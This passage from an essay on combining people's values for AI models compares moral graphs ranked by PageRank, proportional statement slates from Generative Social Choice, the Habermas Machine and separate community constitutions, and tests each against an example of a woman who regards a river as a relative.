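One value is "wiser" than another in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with further concerns. For example, participants agreed that helping a user put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of viewpoints.

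The team tried this with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes. About 97% ended up with a card, and the process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly, even when others had judged another value wiser. Participants also rated the process higher than two comparable exercises on Polis on every relevant survey question.

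The links alone don't show which value a model should follow, so the researchers rank the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values link to it. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, so that B links to A and A links to D. A and D have one incoming link each, but under the usual settings D scores 0.47 and A only 0.34, because D's link comes from A, which scores higher than B (0.18). These scores put the values back on a common scale, though only within one context, and they come from comparisons that people made without numbers.

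This can help a minority. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had an abortion or considered one, rose in the ranking as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly under a simple count of votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

Participants endorsed cards written for other scenarios about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers also took this as a good sign, concluding that the values apply to new situations. But the same figures would appear if the cards were so general that they suited almost any situation.

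A bigger worry is that GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write stories in both directions for every pair of values and count how often people approve of both.

The method may also remove category differences at the first stage. When a participant says "Abortion is murder", the researchers treat this as a slogan, and GPT-4 asks about choices the participant has made. One criterion that came out of the interviews was to help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. People on both sides can respect that criterion, but "Abortion is murder" is also a claim about what a fetus is, which the criterion leaves out. The study found that people whose first answers were highly ideological felt just as well represented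 by their cards as everyone else. This counts in the method's favour, although someone can feel represented by a card that omits her main claim.

The woman's statement would probably be treated the same way. GPT-4 would ask what she pays attention to, and her card might list what she owes the river and what it gives her family. That would preserve more than any of the World Values Survey's codes, and she could edit the card to include the word "relative". Software might later merge it with a card about caring for nature. Participants might also approve of a story in which a villager learns to balance loyalty to the river against everyone's needs. Her card would then stay in the graph with a link pointing away from it, and a model that followed the highest-ranked value would not use it. The card could still rank highest in a narrower context, such as advising someone who regards a place as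 family, if GPT-4 generated that context.

In about 4% of cases, the researchers found a conflict they could not resolve and left it out of the graph, so the model has to use its own discretion. They had not yet tested a model trained on a moral graph, so they did not know how much people would like its answers.

### Places in proportion to support

The method in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) produces a slate rather than a single winner. A slate is a short list of statements that together represent a population, much as a parliament elected by proportional representation does. With *n* people and *k* places on the slate, any group of *n*/*k* people who agree deserves a place. For 100 people and five places, that means a group of 20.

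To apply this rule, the researchers assign an equal number of people to each statement on the slate. The slate fails if at least 20 people would all rate the same missing statement at or above a certain level but rate their assigned statements below that level. The test uses a limited common scale, since it treats the same rating from two people as the same level of support. But it never adds ratings, so one group's enthusiasm can't cancel out another group's objection.

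Language models make the method practical because nobody has to write the possible statements in advance. One part of the system predicts how a given person would rate any statement, and another drafts statements that 20 people should rate highly. The system adds the best draft to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the process with everyone else. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents a system called PROSE, which extends the approach to cope with errors in the model's predictions and to limit the total length of the slate.

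The original team tested its method on abortion in the United States. Three of the five statements on the slate were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life, so the slate showed a disagreement that a search for consensus would have played down.

If 20 of the 100 people regard the river as a relative and no other statement suits them, the woman's view gets a place. A model may draft the statement, but her group's ratings provide some protection against wording that calls the river precious instead of a relative. Under group-aware consensus, those 20 people could have blocked other people's statements but could not have secured a place for their own view.

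If only six people share her view, it is left off a slate of five statements. A group of six is guaranteed a place only on a slate of 17 or more. The system still assigns those six people to one of the five statements, perhaps one about protecting nature, and the final report could then count them in the 20% of the population that the statement is said to represent.

A slate also doesn't determine what a model should do. It could help a chatbot describe the range of opinion on the dam. But if the chatbot acted on each statement in proportion to its support, its advice would respect the woman's view in one conversation out of five. An agent that must either file or withhold a permit application can't follow all five statements, so the developer would still need a rule for choosing among them.

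### Drafting a statement for the group

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for words that a small group can accept. It grew out of work at DeepMind by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. People in Britain formed groups of four or five and wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft. The software then combined the predictions with this formula:

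W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the result depends on the least satisfied members. If α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it gives the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it gives the lowest rating. With two invented drafts, the winner depends on α:

| Draft | Agreement of five people, from 1 to 7 | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
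|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 4.74 | 1 |
| Mild | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4.78 | 4 |

Bakker and colleagues state that, for simplicity, they assume preferences can be measured in numbers and compared between people, which is full commensuration. In their tests, the choice of α did not reliably change how much people agreed with the result. People preferred the statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time.

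One of their randomly chosen examples shows that reaching agreement can mean dropping a participant's demand. One participant wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another thought that only some of the lower limits should come down, and a third thought that most limits were fine. The model generated a statement that current limits were appropriate, with proposals for stricter enforcement and for educating people about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included the first participant's concern about pollution but not the demand for lower limits.

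The Habermas Machine improved on this by combining predicted rankings instead of scores, so it no longer has to assume that one person's 5 equals another's. It also lets participants criticise a draft, then uses their criticisms to write new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that the statements gave prominence to dissenting views instead of just appealing to the majority.

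Later criticism has focused less on these results than on what they mean for deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well language models do such tasks.

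It is also hard to say whether convergence is a success. The legal scholar Richard Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argue that people can rationally order their preferences on public questions only after taking part in democratic institutions. On that view, someone who changes her mind during a discussion may be working out what she thinks. But she may also be giving up a claim nobody else understood, and a measure of how divided the group is would improve either way.

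In a group of five, the first draft the woman sees might say that the river has deep significance for the community. She could reply that this isn't what she said. A revised draft might then say, "Some of us regard the river as a relative, and no wetland could replace it." This would keep her claim almost as she stated it, but as the view of some members. This chance to correct the summary is the method's biggest advantage for category differences, and most projects that collect opinions on AI don't offer it.

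The advantage is harder to keep at scale. A thousand people in groups of five would produce 200 statements, and anyone training one model on them would have to sort and merge them without the woman there to object.

### Separate constitutions for separate communities

Developers could also use several sets of rules instead of one. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest splitting into separate personalised models when people's judgements form a cycle, though they mention voting as an alternative. CIP's community models already give small groups their own constitutions.

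Separation has respectable philosophical support. Michael Walzer argued in 1983 that different goods belong to different spheres of life, each with its own norms for distributing them, and that using success in one sphere to take over another is unjust. Similarly, a village could decide how its own assistant discusses the river without asking the rest of the country to accept its view of rivers.

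The woman's statement could then be kept word for word, and her neighbours would know what it meant. But villages have minorities too, and a young man who hopes to work on the dam might find that his assistant treats the project as an attack on a family member. Giving him a different constitution would solve his problem, but if everyone could opt out this way, the village would no longer have a common one.

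Separation also does little for decisions that affect several communities. Suppose the village's assistant helps the woman write to the planning authority, the company's assistant prepares its application, and the authority uses a third model to summarise thousands of submissions. If this model reports that some residents have "strong emotional ties to the river", her statement is lost where it mattered most, even though the village's constitution protected it. The authority's model also needs rules, and the village and the company have to share them.

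They might agree on some of these rules even though they disagree about the river. One rule could require a summary to report people's claims in their own terms, and to describe a claim about the world as a feeling only if the person who made it did. The company could accept this rule without believing that rivers are relatives, and would probably want the same protection for its own submissions. Officials would still have to grant or refuse the permit, but they would know what the woman had said.
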